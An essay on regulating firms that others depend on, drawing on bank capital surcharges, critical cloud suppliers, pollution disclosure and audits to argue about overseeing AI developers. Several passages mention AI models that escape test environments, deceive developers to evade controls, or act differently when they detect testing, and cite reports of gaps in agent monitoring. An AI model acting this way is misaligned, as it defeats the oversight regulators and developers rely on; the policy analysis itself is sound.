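A bank just above a threshold can gain a lot from a small, temporary cut in its score. Suppose the imaginary bank has grown and now scores 232. Getting back to 229 would reduce the capital it must hold by €2.5 billion. Privately negotiated derivatives make up a fifteenth of the score, so the bank could lose those three points by reducing that indicator by 45 points. If it started with 4 percent of the world total, or 400 points, it would have to cut its derivatives by about 11 percent. Because banks have reported their year-end holdings, the cut would need to last only until the new year.

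*Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) tested whether banks do this, using data on 70 large banks in 16 jurisdictions from 2010 to 2022. Activity falls at year-end for many reasons, including holidays and other regulations, so the study isolated the effect of the surcharge by comparing banks close to a threshold with banks further away. The two groups behaved similarly before the surcharge took effect in 2016. Afterwards, the banks close to a threshold cut their derivatives at year-end significantly more than the others.

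Naylor and colleagues estimate that the surcharge reduces the face value of derivatives by about €30 trillion each year-end, which is around 5 percent of the world total and half of the year-end decline. Face value is much larger than the money at risk. The evidence for repos, a type of short-term secured loan, is weaker. Naylor and colleagues also cite Garcia and others, who estimate that year-end cuts lowered capital requirements for up to 13 European banks between 2014 and 2020 and kept three of them off the list.

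The Financial Services Forum's *GSIB Scores and Window Dressing* disputes this for American banks. It examined data from 2018 to 2023 and found no "clear, compelling, and incontrovertible case" that they systematically did the same. The Forum represents the banks subject to the surcharge, and "incontrovertible" is a demanding standard. Still, it reasonably objects that other economic forces also affect the figures, which is why comparing banks near a threshold with banks far from it is useful.

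It is harder to establish whether banks have become less central for the rest of the year. Each score is a share of a total, so if every bank halved its derivatives, no bank's score would change. The first list, in 2011, and the latest one each have 29 banks, but the system could have become safer or more dangerous in the meantime without changing that number.

Regulators can make it less rewarding for banks to cut their indicators temporarily. Aiken, Barger and colleagues (2026), in *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal*, recommended that the Federal Reserve average some indicators over the whole year and raise the American capital surcharge in steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5. For a bank with €500 billion of risk-weighted assets, crossing a threshold would raise required capital by €500 million instead of €2.5 billion. On 1 December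 2026 the Federal Reserve was still preparing the final rule, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

AI laws also have thresholds, and a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold in the American state laws has a reason to get below it. A firm can't lower its revenue for a day as easily as its derivatives holdings, but a measure of network position, such as the number of hospitals or banks that use a model, might be easier to manipulate.

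### Suppliers that banks cannot do without

Banks also depend on cloud companies. Many run their payments and customer accounts on computers rented from the same few providers, so an outage at one could stop several banks at once. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in 2021 that this reliance could threaten financial stability without more direct oversight, according to HM Treasury (2024).

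The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets financial supervisors directly oversee technology suppliers they designate as "critical". To decide which suppliers qualify, they consider how badly a supplier's failure would disrupt finance, how much important firms rely on it, and how easily those firms could switch. These criteria closely match the definition of network position, and none requires the supplier to be large. The first list, published in November 2025, had 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. None of the 19 specialises in training AI models.

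The EU regime also uses the network to enforce its recommendations. Supervisors can fine a supplier that withholds information, but their recommendations for reducing risks are not binding. If the supplier ignores them, national authorities can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using the service. The supplier then loses customers, which may matter more to it than a fine.

Britain's version began operating in 2025, and the Treasury named the first four "critical third parties" in July 2026. They are the local or regional arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The Bank of England and two other regulators can now demand information from them, assess their resilience, and make and enforce rules. These powers cover only the critical services the companies provide to finance, according to the UK Government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for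 major technology providers*. Banks remain responsible for their choice of supplier.

Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* notes that a parliamentary committee had asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. The July list met only the part of that request about cloud providers. Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, but the Treasury chose them as cloud suppliers. The government has said it may add more firms.

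Leaving AI developers out of designation made some sense when banks used chatbots for minor tasks that staff could do themselves. It makes less sense once banks use a developer's model to detect fraud or answer most of their customers. But designation would deal mainly with service interruptions. If fifty banks used the same model and it misjudged the same kind of loan, the service would keep running, so a supervisor checking for outages might not notice the problem.

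Designation has also been slow. The Financial Policy Committee began monitoring the risk in 2017, Parliament passed the law in 2023, and oversight of the first suppliers started in 2026. If a regulator takes nine years to start overseeing an AI developer, dozens of industries may already depend on that developer by then.

### From chips to deployers

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) divides the AI industry into seven stages, from chipmakers to the people who use AI. The table shows the main business stages and lists chipmaking machines separately. The times are rough estimates.

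| Stage | Examples | When customers would notice a failure | How hard it would be to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | ASML | After months or years, since existing machines would keep working | Nobody else makes the most advanced kind |
| Chips | Nvidia, TSMC | After weeks or months, since installed chips would keep working | Very hard for TSMC, which makes about 90 percent of advanced chips |
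| Cloud computing | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | Within minutes | Weeks or months for a large customer |
| Model developer | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Within minutes | Hours for a simple chatbot, months for a system built and tested around one model |
| Deployer | A bank or hospital that uses a model | Within minutes | Depends on the service |

ASML is the least replaceable company in the table, but its customers would have time to react to a disruption. A cloud company is easier to replace, but an outage could stop thousands of businesses within hours. Preventing outages is therefore more urgent for cloud companies, while ASML's customers most need a second supplier, which could take a decade to develop.

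Customers at the end of the supply chain can also find it hard to see what they depend on. A hospital might pay for models from two developers so that one can cover for the other, without realising that both run on the same cloud and could fail together. Only someone who can see both developers' contracts would notice, which is a good reason to make developers tell a regulator which clouds they rely on.

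### Asking a central firm to oversee others

The argument so far is that a central firm needs stricter oversight because its failure would spread. Governments can also enlist a central firm to oversee the firms that depend on it, which calls for different rules. Requiring a cloud company to check its customers' identities could help catch one that is training a dangerous model, but it wouldn't prevent an outage or make a supplier like Nvidia more resilient.

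Braithwaite came to the idea of enlistment by considering poor countries, whose governments often cannot impose a tough penalty on a powerful corporation. Influenced by Peter Drahos, a scholar of regulation, he proposed a pyramid of networked escalation. When persuasion fails, the regulator brings in more partners with some hold over the firm, such as campaign groups, foreign regulators or other businesses, instead of relying on heavier penalties. Similarly, a country without a frontier AI developer may have little hold over one in California, but more over the local branch of a cloud company that the developer relies on.

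Oil tanker regulation shows how a firm's dependence on other firms can make oversight easier. International rules once limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but crews routinely broke them because hardly anyone was watching. Later rules required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, so that crews no longer had to pump it out of dirty oil tanks. Ronald Mitchell found in *Regime Design Matters* (1994) that owners almost always obeyed, although the tanks were expensive. An owner needed a shipbuilder to build the tanker, a classification society to certify it and an insurer to cover it. All of them could see whether it had the tanks, and they had little to gain from helping the owner cheat.

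Two proposals would give cloud companies a similar role in AI. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes a plan by Egan and Heim to make these companies verify who is renting large amounts of computing power for advanced AI, much as banks must identify their customers to prevent money laundering. Heim and others would go further and have cloud companies protect the systems they host, record how much computing power customers use, check customers' claims about their training, and cut off those who break the rules.

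Governments can also intervene through chips. Curl and Rozenshtein note that a government can deny someone chips, count the operations a chip performs, and deal with very few suppliers. The American government already restricts exports of advanced chips, though it has repeatedly changed which ones China may buy. Researchers have also proposed building features into chips that would reveal large training runs to a regulator, but these would need more technical work first.

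Controls this far up the chain are blunt because the same chips can train a model to find new medicines or one to design weapons, so a ban on sales stops both. Curl and Rozenshtein add that restrictions encourage buyers to find other suppliers or train models with less computing power, which makes the restrictions less effective. Cloud companies know more about their customers and could be more selective, but closer monitoring intrudes more on their customers' privacy.

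Oversight also depends on whether the customer is training a model or using one. A large training run involves one identifiable customer and thousands of chips for weeks or months. Using a model involves a stream of small requests, often from other companies' software, and an attacker can spread them across many accounts. Ansari reviewed 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI models in use and found commercial technology for 15 of them, but he judged none adequate if a determined government was running the model.

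The oil tanker example also depended on the partners' incentives, which are worse in AI. Google and Microsoft sell cloud computing to developers and compete with them. Amazon rents computers to Anthropic and has invested in it. A cloud company might therefore be too hard on a competitor or too soft on a valuable customer. The one-shot condition, G ≤ pS, also applies to the enlisted firm. If a cloud company would lose $200 million of profit by reporting a developer and has a one in five chance of being caught for staying silent, the penalty for silence must be at least $1 billion.

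Firms with close ties sometimes still report flaws in each other's products, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. But that flaw seems to have been minor, so a regulator should check a supplier's report before acting on it.

Some developers have no outside cloud company that a regulator could enlist. Google trains its models in its own data centres on chips it designs, so the nearest independent partner with much relevant information may be TSMC, which knows how many chips it has made but not what Google does with them. A regulator would need its own inspectors for such a company. Open-weight models further weaken oversight through cloud companies, because people can run these models on their own machines.

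### Stopping a firm that others depend on

The more firms that depend on a company, the more damage a regulator does by stopping it. Suppose 5,000 businesses rely on a model, and each would lose $20,000 a day during the 20 days it needed to switch to another. Withdrawing the model would cost them $2 billion. The most central firms, like the largest ones, may therefore face the smallest expected sanction, although their failures would do the most harm.

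Banking rules partly avoid this problem by making owners bear the penalty. A bank that fails to meet its surcharge can stay open, so depositors and borrowers hardly notice, but it must agree a plan to restore its capital, and its supervisor restricts the dividends it can pay until it has done so. An AI regulator could similarly forbid a developer to release new models or sign up new customers until it had fixed a problem, while letting it continue to serve existing customers.

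A developer's customers depend on the computers that run its current models, not on those that train the next one. A regulator worried about a training run could therefore order the developer, or its cloud supplier, to pause that run without interrupting services that hospitals and other customers already use. The developer would lose time, and customers would have to wait for the new model. Blocking a model before release is likewise much less disruptive than withdrawing it afterwards, because customers don't yet depend on it.

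None of this helps when the danger comes from a model already in use. In that case, the regulator has to reduce *t*, the time customers need to find a substitute, in advance. It could require businesses that use AI for essential work to keep a tested alternative, and require developers to make switching easier. If the 5,000 businesses could switch in two days instead of twenty, withdrawal would cost them $200 million instead of $2 billion, and the threat to withdraw the model would be more credible.

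The alternative also needs spare capacity. If a developer with 40 percent of the market shut down, its competitors would have to serve two-thirds more demand than before, probably within hours and perhaps using the same cloud providers. A regulator would have to decide in advance which users get computing power first. Hospitals and payment systems should come before advertising, but a developer left to choose might favour whoever pays most.

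## How much an outsider can see

Even if hospitals and banks all have a backup model ready, it helps only if somebody notices that the first one is dangerous. That depends on observability, meaning the chance of detection and the reliability of the signals.

Transparency, the amount a company publishes, is different from how much an outsider can see. A developer can publish hundreds of pages about a model's skill at mathematics and leave out a failed safety test. A factory that publishes nothing is still easy to observe if the regulator has a sensor in its chimney.

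Under the one-shot condition, G ≤ pS, the penalty needed to deter a company rises as the chance of detection falls. Suppose a company gains $40 million from a breach. If the regulator has a one in two chance of detecting it, a penalty of $80 million is enough. If the chance is one in ten, the penalty must be $400 million. That may be more than the law allows or a court would impose, in which case the regulator has to improve detection instead. False alarms also raise the required penalty, because a company that expects punishment even when it is careful has less to lose by breaking the rule.

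### When the regulator misreads cooperation

Tit-for-tat is especially sensitive to mistakes. Suppose a firm and a regulator both follow it, and the regulator once mistakes compliance for evasion. In the next round, the regulator is strict although the firm is still complying. The firm retaliates by evading in the round after that, when the regulator is flexible again, and the two go on retaliating in turn. With the textbook payoffs, the firm alternates between 0 and 5, averaging 2.5 a round instead of the 3 it would get from steady cooperation.

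Mistakes also weaken the hold that tit-for-tat has on a firm that simply calculates. When the regulator is flexible, evading gains the firm 2 at once (5 instead of 3). In the next round, a complying firm gets 3 from a flexible regulator and 0 from a strict one, so strict treatment costs it 3. Let *p₁* be the chance that the regulator is strict after an evasion, and *p₀* the chance that it is strict after compliance. With a discount factor of *w*, the firm keeps complying when

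**3w(p₁ − p₀) ≥ 2**, which means **w(p₁ − p₀) ≥ 2/3**

If the regulator makes no mistakes, this is the threshold of 2/3 from Scholz's game, and an average company with a factor of 0.8 is above it. If the regulator misses one evasion in ten and wrongly accuses one complying firm in ten, the left side falls to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the company does better by evading.

A regulator can stop the cycle of retaliation by overlooking some apparent breaches, but it will then overlook some real ones. Checking the evidence before punishing is better, because it reduces false accusations without letting evaders go unpunished. The government might have avoided shutting down Fable 5 if it had first tested whether weaker models could do the same things.

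### When polluters publish their own figures

Since 1987, American factories with at least ten full-time employees have had to report their releases of listed chemicals to the Toxics Release Inventory, the register that King and Lenox used to study Responsible Care. The publicity was meant to shame polluters into improving. Reported releases fell by more than 45 percent between 1988 and 1994, and many people credited the register.

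*Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui, 2005) tested this on oil refineries. The refineries became cleaner, but not because of disclosure alone. Much of the improvement was a by-product of ordinary rules on other air pollutants, since equipment that removes those pollutants also removes some toxic chemicals. Refineries were also cleaner in states that had set their own targets for toxic releases.

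Investors seem to have played a smaller part than earlier studies suggested. Those studies found that heavy polluters' shares fell when the figures came out. Bui points out that every company's figures came out on the same day, so the studies could not treat each fall as a separate event. After correcting for this, Bui found no significant effect on oil companies' shares. Bui thinks the register most likely reduced pollution by giving state and local governments the information they needed to write stricter rules.

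The figures were doubtful because companies estimated their own releases and the government checked the quality of reports from only about 50 plants at a time. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with data from the government's air monitors and found that large reported cuts did not always show up in the monitors' readings. It also compared the first digits of the reported figures and the readings. In many natural sets of measurements, about 30 percent of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5 percent begin with 9. The monitors' readings showed a similar pattern, but companies' reports for lead and nitric acid did not, which suggests that those reports were inaccurate.

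Errors can also make a company look worse than it is. The register showed dangerous emissions in Portland, but a reporter at ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found that this was a false alarm.

Even accurate figures can direct effort to the wrong place, because a company that wants a better headline number will cut whatever is cheapest to cut. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel found that large firms reduced their total emissions but did not significantly reduce the most harmful ones. Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp report in *Information Disclosure Policy* that, in states that passed the raw data on to the public, the pounds of chemicals released fell but health risks changed little.

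Better evidence for publicity comes from China, where governments did the publishing. *Transparency by Chinese cities reduces pollution violations and improves air quality* (Liu, Buntaine and colleagues, 2025) describes a national experiment with randomly chosen cities. Greater openness by city governments reduced violations and made the air cleaner. Publishing what a regulator knows and does may therefore achieve more than publishing what companies choose to estimate.

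### What DuPont kept to itself

DuPont made Teflon, the non-stick coating, using PFOA, a chemical that does not break down in nature and builds up in human blood. The company released PFOA from a plant in West Virginia for six decades, and until the early 2000s neighbours and regulators knew almost nothing about it. Then a farming family sued after their cattle died, and DuPont had to hand over internal documents. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses thousands of these documents to reconstruct what DuPont's executives knew.

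By 1984 DuPont knew from its own scientists that PFOA harmed animals and persisted in the body. Two of seven babies born to workers exposed to it had birth defects, and the company had moved women out of the unit. Employees had also quietly collected tap water from nearby communities, and tests had found PFOA in it. At a meeting that May, executives could choose to stop using the chemical, burn the waste, or carry on as before. They carried on, and the company more than doubled production.

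Burning the waste would have cost about $19 million in 1984 money, while Shapira and Zingales put the damage to people's health at $369 million or more. For the company, though, what counted was the penalty. DuPont eventually paid about $1.1 billion in fines, settlements and related costs, but most of it came between 2005 and 2017. Discounted back to 1984, that was worth only about $100 million. The company would therefore gain by burning the waste only if

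**19 ≤ p × 100**, which means **p ≥ 0.19**

If executives thought the chance of being caught was below 19 percent, polluting was the profitable choice. If they had expected to pay the $1.1 billion immediately, a 2 percent chance would have been enough to deter them.

Nobody knows how likely the executives thought it was that DuPont would be caught. Shapira and Zingales think the chance was below 19 percent, because getting caught depended on several unlikely events, including the arrival of a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies and a new legal doctrine in West Virginia. Four independent events that each have a 50 percent chance will all happen only about 6 percent of the time. This argument may underestimate the chance, since a leak or a different lawsuit could also have exposed the company. The executives may also have been less certain of the harm than the calculation implies.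 A memo from the meeting recorded a consensus that low-level exposure to the chemical was not a health hazard, although it left out important evidence.

The law relied on DuPont to report the danger of PFOA. Under a 1976 act, the government could restrict a chemical already on the market only if it had evidence of a substantial risk, and that evidence had to come mainly from the manufacturer. A company could tell itself that the risk it had found was not yet substantial. DuPont reported PFOA under several names, and when levels near the plant exceeded its own guideline of 1 part per billion, it raised the guideline to 150. When its scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

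Many other companies had also failed to report chemical risks. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency offered reduced penalties for late reports and received 11,000, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined.

Heavier fines might not have helped. If DuPont had faced twice the penalty but hidden its conduct well enough to halve the chance of detection, the expected penalty would have stayed the same. Shapira and Zingales warn that larger sanctions may give companies more reason to suppress information. They would rather let insiders sue a polluter on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty.

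Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because such a respected company seemed unlikely to behave this way. One case cannot show how common such concealment is, but this one shows that a duty to report can fail for decades when only the company has the evidence.

### Auditors whom the plants did not choose

In the Indian state of Gujarat, the most polluting factories have had to hire an outside auditor every year since 1996. The regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and it used these powers. In the year before a later experiment, it cut off water or power at least once to about one in ten of the plants studied. But officials made little use of the audit reports because they believed the reports were false.

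In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to new rules for two years. The table compares the two groups. "Just below the limit" means 75 to 100 percent of the legal limit.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
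| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid the auditor | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Independent engineers repeated 20 percent of readings, unannounced |
| Extra pay for accuracy | None | In the second year |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73 percent | 39 percent |
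| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to independent engineers | 19 percent | 14 percent |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29 percent | About 5 percent |

An ordinary audit cost less than the measurements it was supposed to include, so some auditors probably never took them. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the reform did not work simply by attracting more honest people.

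The reform also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. The dirtiest plants, which had most to fear from the regulator, made most of the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The reform added no new penalties for polluters, but the regulator already had severe sanctions, and better information made them more credible.

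Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the extra pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the money mattered, but that comparison was not randomized. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, random assignment would do little good if the fee were too low to cover the work.

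Unlike the certifiers in Responsible Care, these auditors measured pollution itself, which may explain why auditing worked better in Gujarat.

The White House accord, under which each company hires its own auditor by the end of December, resembles Gujarat's old system. A government could instead assign auditors from an approved list, pay them from a levy on developers, and have a second evaluator repeat some of the tests. If an auditor falsifies five of 50 results, a second evaluator who repeats ten of the tests, chosen at random and without warning, has a 69 percent chance of picking at least one with a false result.

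Repeating an AI test is harder than repeating a pollution reading, however. The result can depend on how the evaluator phrases a request, which tools the model has and how long it is allowed to work, so two honest evaluators can disagree. The second evaluator would need the exact model and settings the first one used. Otherwise the regulator might punish an auditor for an innocent difference.

### What developers let outsiders see

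Anyone with an account can test a released AI model, and outsiders often find flaws this way. But they cannot see what data the developer used, which safety tests it abandoned, or what went wrong in its lab.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the latest edition of a yearly survey of what AI companies disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40, and companies revealed least about training data, computing power, and how people use the models after release. Stanford University (2025) divides the 13 companies into three groups, with scores of around 75, 35 and 15. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, and concludes that openness depends mostly on how much each company cares about being open.

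The fall in the average calls for some caution, because the researchers changed their criteria in 2025 and scored some companies for the first time. The results are also a year old. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covered models such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, which newer ones have since replaced. California's law on safety frameworks was not yet in force at the time.

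IBM had the highest score, although it does not train the most capable models. Its score shows how transparency differs from observability. Companies score points for publishing information, but a regulator worried about catastrophe needs to know about the most dangerous models and whether the published information is true.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can use a powerful model for months to write code or do research without releasing it. Outsiders can't test such a model unless the developer agrees, even though it could escape from a test environment or a thief could steal its weights.

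Rules that apply only to released models could make this problem worse. American power plants offer a parallel. Since 2010, plants that emit more than 25,000 tons of greenhouse gases a year have had to disclose their emissions. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, found that these plants reduced their carbon dioxide emission rates by 7 percent. But companies that also owned smaller plants shifted emissions to them. Niskanen Center's *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel fired power plants* (2024) estimates that emission rates at those smaller plants rose by 25 to 60 percent. If developers had to make disclosures only once they released a model, they would likewise have a reason to keep their most worrying models to themselves.

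Some laws already cover AI models that companies use internally. The European AI Act applies to them with only narrow exceptions, though Ansari notes that nobody has worked out in detail how its duties apply. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state therefore learns only what the developer has noticed and chosen to include.

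The developer may not notice everything. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 experts to describe how advances in AI could make it harder to audit models before deployment, monitor them in use, and investigate incidents afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) that OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents had gaps.

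A regulator that relies on the developer for information has the same gaps. If a developer detects 60 percent of its models' dangerous actions and reports half of those, the regulator learns of 30 percent. Perfect honesty would raise that to 60 percent, and only better monitoring could raise it further. A law that punishes companies for hiding what they know, but doesn't require them to look for problems, may discourage them from looking. DuPont's decision to postpone its study is an example of this danger.

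### Reporting incidents

After vetoing an AI safety bill in 2024, California's governor asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Companies would disclose more about their safety practices, outsiders would check the claims, and the law would protect whistleblowers. The report also proposed a system for reporting harm after a model's release, similar to the one doctors and drug companies use to report side effects. Existing agencies could act on many of these reports, and the rest would show lawmakers where agencies needed new powers.

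California now requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours when its law takes effect in January 2027.

How much an outsider can see depends heavily on what counts as an incident. California's definition mostly covers events that have already injured someone or caused a catastrophe, though it also includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. It may not cover a model that breaks out of a test environment and enters another company's computers without hurting anyone. Yet such near misses are what a regulator most needs to hear about, because they can reveal a weakness before it causes a disaster.

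Developers will also report more if reporting costs them less than staying silent. In the earlier example, a breach gains a company $40 million and the regulator has a one in ten chance of detecting it. If the penalty is $400 million, a company that stays silent expects to lose $40 million, so it has no financial reason to stay silent if the penalty for a breach it reports itself is $40 million or less. A reduced penalty of exactly $40 million still takes away the whole gain, so leniency need not make the breach profitable. A near miss that broke no rule should carry no penalty.

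A regulator should be careful about comparing companies by the number of incidents they report. The company with the most reports may have the most dangerous models, or it may have the best monitoring and the most honest staff. In the second case, a regulator that punished the company for the number would again be mistaking cooperation for a sign of danger.

### What an auditor can inspect

An outside auditor's findings depend on how much access it has. The table shows what different kinds of access make possible.

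| Access to | What the auditor can check | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | How the released model responds, and whether its safeguards are easy to get round | Abilities that the safeguards hide |
| The model without its safeguards | Whether it could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon | How the company uses the model internally |
| Test records, activity logs and staff | Whether the company did what it says and dealt with known problems | Problems that nobody recorded |
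| Unreleased models and the systems that monitor them | Whether the company could detect a dangerous action during internal use | Behaviour that appears only in situations nobody tested |

Even with the fullest access, an auditor can't rely entirely on test results, because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and may then behave differently. A good result is therefore weaker evidence than a low pollution reading from a factory chimney. Developers also have legitimate reasons to limit access. For example, giving an auditor a copy of a model's weights creates another place from which they could be stolen. Inspecting the model on the developer's own computers would reduce that risk, if the auditor could confirm that it was testing the right model.

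A developer could close the accounts of researchers who test its models without a contract, or sue them for breaking its terms of use. Bommasani and colleagues recommend legal protection for outside evaluators. This would help evaluators test released models but would not give them access to the laboratory.

### Stricter rules or better information

People draw opposite conclusions from poor observability. Some argue that it calls for stricter rules, because penalties must be larger if the regulator rarely detects a breach, and waiting for proof is dangerous if the harm could be irreversible. When the government has to prove that a product is harmful, a company benefits from everybody's ignorance, as DuPont did, and approval regulation removes that benefit.

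Others reply that regulators cannot enforce a strict rule on conduct they cannot see. A careless developer would break the rule in secret and get ahead of careful rivals that bore the cost of obeying it. Gujarat's regulator could shut factories down, but false audit reports protected many of the worst polluters. On this view, governments should first require companies to provide information, and write stricter rules once they can detect violations.

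Which argument is right depends on whether outsiders can see if a given rule is being followed. Oil tanker crews could exceed the limits on discharges at sea without being seen, but owners could not hide that a ship lacked a required ballast tank. The public release of an AI model is also hard to hide. A government can therefore require approval for release even if it knows little about what happens inside the developer's laboratory, as long as it has useful tests to run.

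A rule about how a developer uses models internally is more like the limit on discharges at sea, so the regulator has to get information first. The developer could keep a register of its most capable internal models, preserve logs of what they do, and let inspectors examine both without notice. Most of this could stay confidential, because the regulator needs the details more than the public does.

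A duty to report information also needs enforcement, since DuPont had such a duty and it was not enough. Penalties should be heaviest for destroying records or lying to inspectors, and much lighter for problems that a company reports promptly. Rewarding employees who expose concealment would help, because employees may know about it long before any inspector does.

A regulator could also use its power over releases to enforce the duties it finds harder to monitor. A developer that refused to let inspectors examine its internal models, for instance, could lose permission to release the next one. That would be a serious threat to a company that depends on new products, but not to one that planned to keep its best models to itself. To influence such a company, the government would need help from the company's employees or from the firms that supply its chips and computing power.

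## Which AI firms each degree of oversight should reach

A developer that keeps its best models to itself needs different oversight from one that sells them to millions of people, and a clinic that uses a chatbot to book appointments needs very little. A regulator can apply the most intrusive regime to one firm while leaving its competitors alone, which Ayres and Braithwaite call partial-industry regulation. Their chapter on it corrects the impression, given by the strategy pyramid earlier in their book, that a whole industry must be on one level at a time.

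### Regulating only some of the firms

Their clearest example is the American long-distance telephone market around 1990. AT&T, the dominant company, needed the Federal Communications Commission's approval for its prices, while smaller rivals such as MCI and Sprint could cut theirs freely. Limiting AT&T's price also limited its rivals' prices, because few customers would pay MCI more than AT&T charged. Competition also put pressure on AT&T. One month after MCI announced plans for a nationwide service in selected cities, AT&T asked to lower its prices in many of them.

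Leaving some firms unregulated also makes capture less harmful. A captured regulator with power over the whole industry can do what a cartel would otherwise have to do itself. It can set a price, make firms disclose what they charge, penalise those that undercut the price and refuse licences to newcomers. If the regulator controls only the largest firm, small firms can still undercut it. An honest regulator can also tell from their lower prices that it has set the official price too high.

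The government can instead leave the dominant firm alone and help a small competitor survive, through loans, contracts or subsidies. Large industrial buyers already do this. In one American court case, a company that bought shock absorbers for the pipes in nuclear plants paid to bring a second manufacturer into the market, and the existing manufacturer immediately cut its price. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the government should support a competitor only if a single buyer of everything the industry sold would pay to do so.

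In the 1970s the Australian government bought a pharmaceutical company, partly to help it decide what to pay for drugs. A government could similarly fund a laboratory that trains its own AI models. Government officials would then know what a safety test costs and how long it takes, without relying on figures from Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Why safety differs from price

Regulating AT&T affected MCI because customers could compare the two companies' prices. The same thing can happen with quality, if customers can see it. Michigan paid nursing homes extra for setting up effective residents' councils, which let residents air complaints. Large chains then wanted the same mark of quality, and eventually the lack of a council became a sign of low standards. If regulated AI developers had to protect customers' data and publish their record of outages, customers might come to expect the same from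 unregulated ones.

Ayres and Braithwaite concede that regulating only some firms does not work when the harm falls on outsiders. Forcing some oil companies to prevent spills will not make the others more careful, because a driver buying petrol doesn't suffer from the spill. The rule also raises the regulated companies' costs, which gives their competitors an advantage. Many of the worst dangers from AI also fall on outsiders. A customer who wants a cheap, fast model may not care whether it could help a stranger attack a power station.

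Partial regulation could even increase the total danger, if it drives customers to riskier firms. Let *m* be the share of AI use that regulated firms serve, *k* the fraction by which the rules reduce their risk, and *x* the share of use that moves to unregulated firms. If unregulated use is *h* times as risky as regulated use was before the rules, the total risk rises when

**x(h − 1) > k(m − x)**

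Suppose regulated firms serve 60 percent of use, the rules halve their risk, and unregulated use is three times as risky as regulated use was before the rules. Total risk falls by a sixth if nobody moves, but rises if more than 12 percent of all use moves to unregulated firms. This calculation covers only harm that grows with use, such as misuse by customers. The risk of an accident during training does not depend on the number of customers, but an unregulated developer that saves money on safety can still train its next model sooner.

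The idea that unregulated firms limit regulatory capture applies to safety better than the idea that they affect prices. If a captured regulator imposed a useless test to burden newcomers, a small developer exempt from the rules could keep working and might show that a cheaper test found more problems.

Selective rules also let officials target a company they dislike. Ayres and Braithwaite warn that regulators may threaten a firm with burdensome rules to extract favours, or impose such rules on behalf of its rivals. They think a difference in size justifies different treatment, but among firms of similar size they suggest choosing which to regulate by lottery, by rotation or by worst record, with a right of appeal. The June 2026 order that stopped Fable 5 followed no published criterion of this kind. If legislators set a threshold in advance, AI companies would be better protected from arbitrary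 treatment and would know when stricter rules will begin.

### Where to draw the line

A law on frontier AI can pick out firms by the computing power they use for training, their spending or revenue, what their models can do, or how people use the models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices California must make as it implements its law.

| Line | Example | Main argument for it | Main objection |
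|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train | A developer can estimate it before training begins | Better algorithms produce dangerous models below the line |
| Spending or revenue | Any company that spends over $1 billion a year on AI research | It covers everything a company does, and changes slowly | It misses a dangerous model from a cheaper developer |
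| Tested capability | Any model that can carry out a serious cyberattack | It measures the danger itself | Developers gain by not looking for the capability |
| Use | Any business that uses AI to decide on loans or jobs | It leaves developers free to experiment | It burdens many small users, who can't detect a flaw from training |

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for the second approach, regulating large developers as companies, much as governments regulate banks and insurers. Drug law can focus on the product, but a widely used AI system can suddenly become more dangerous if an attacker finds a way round its safeguards.

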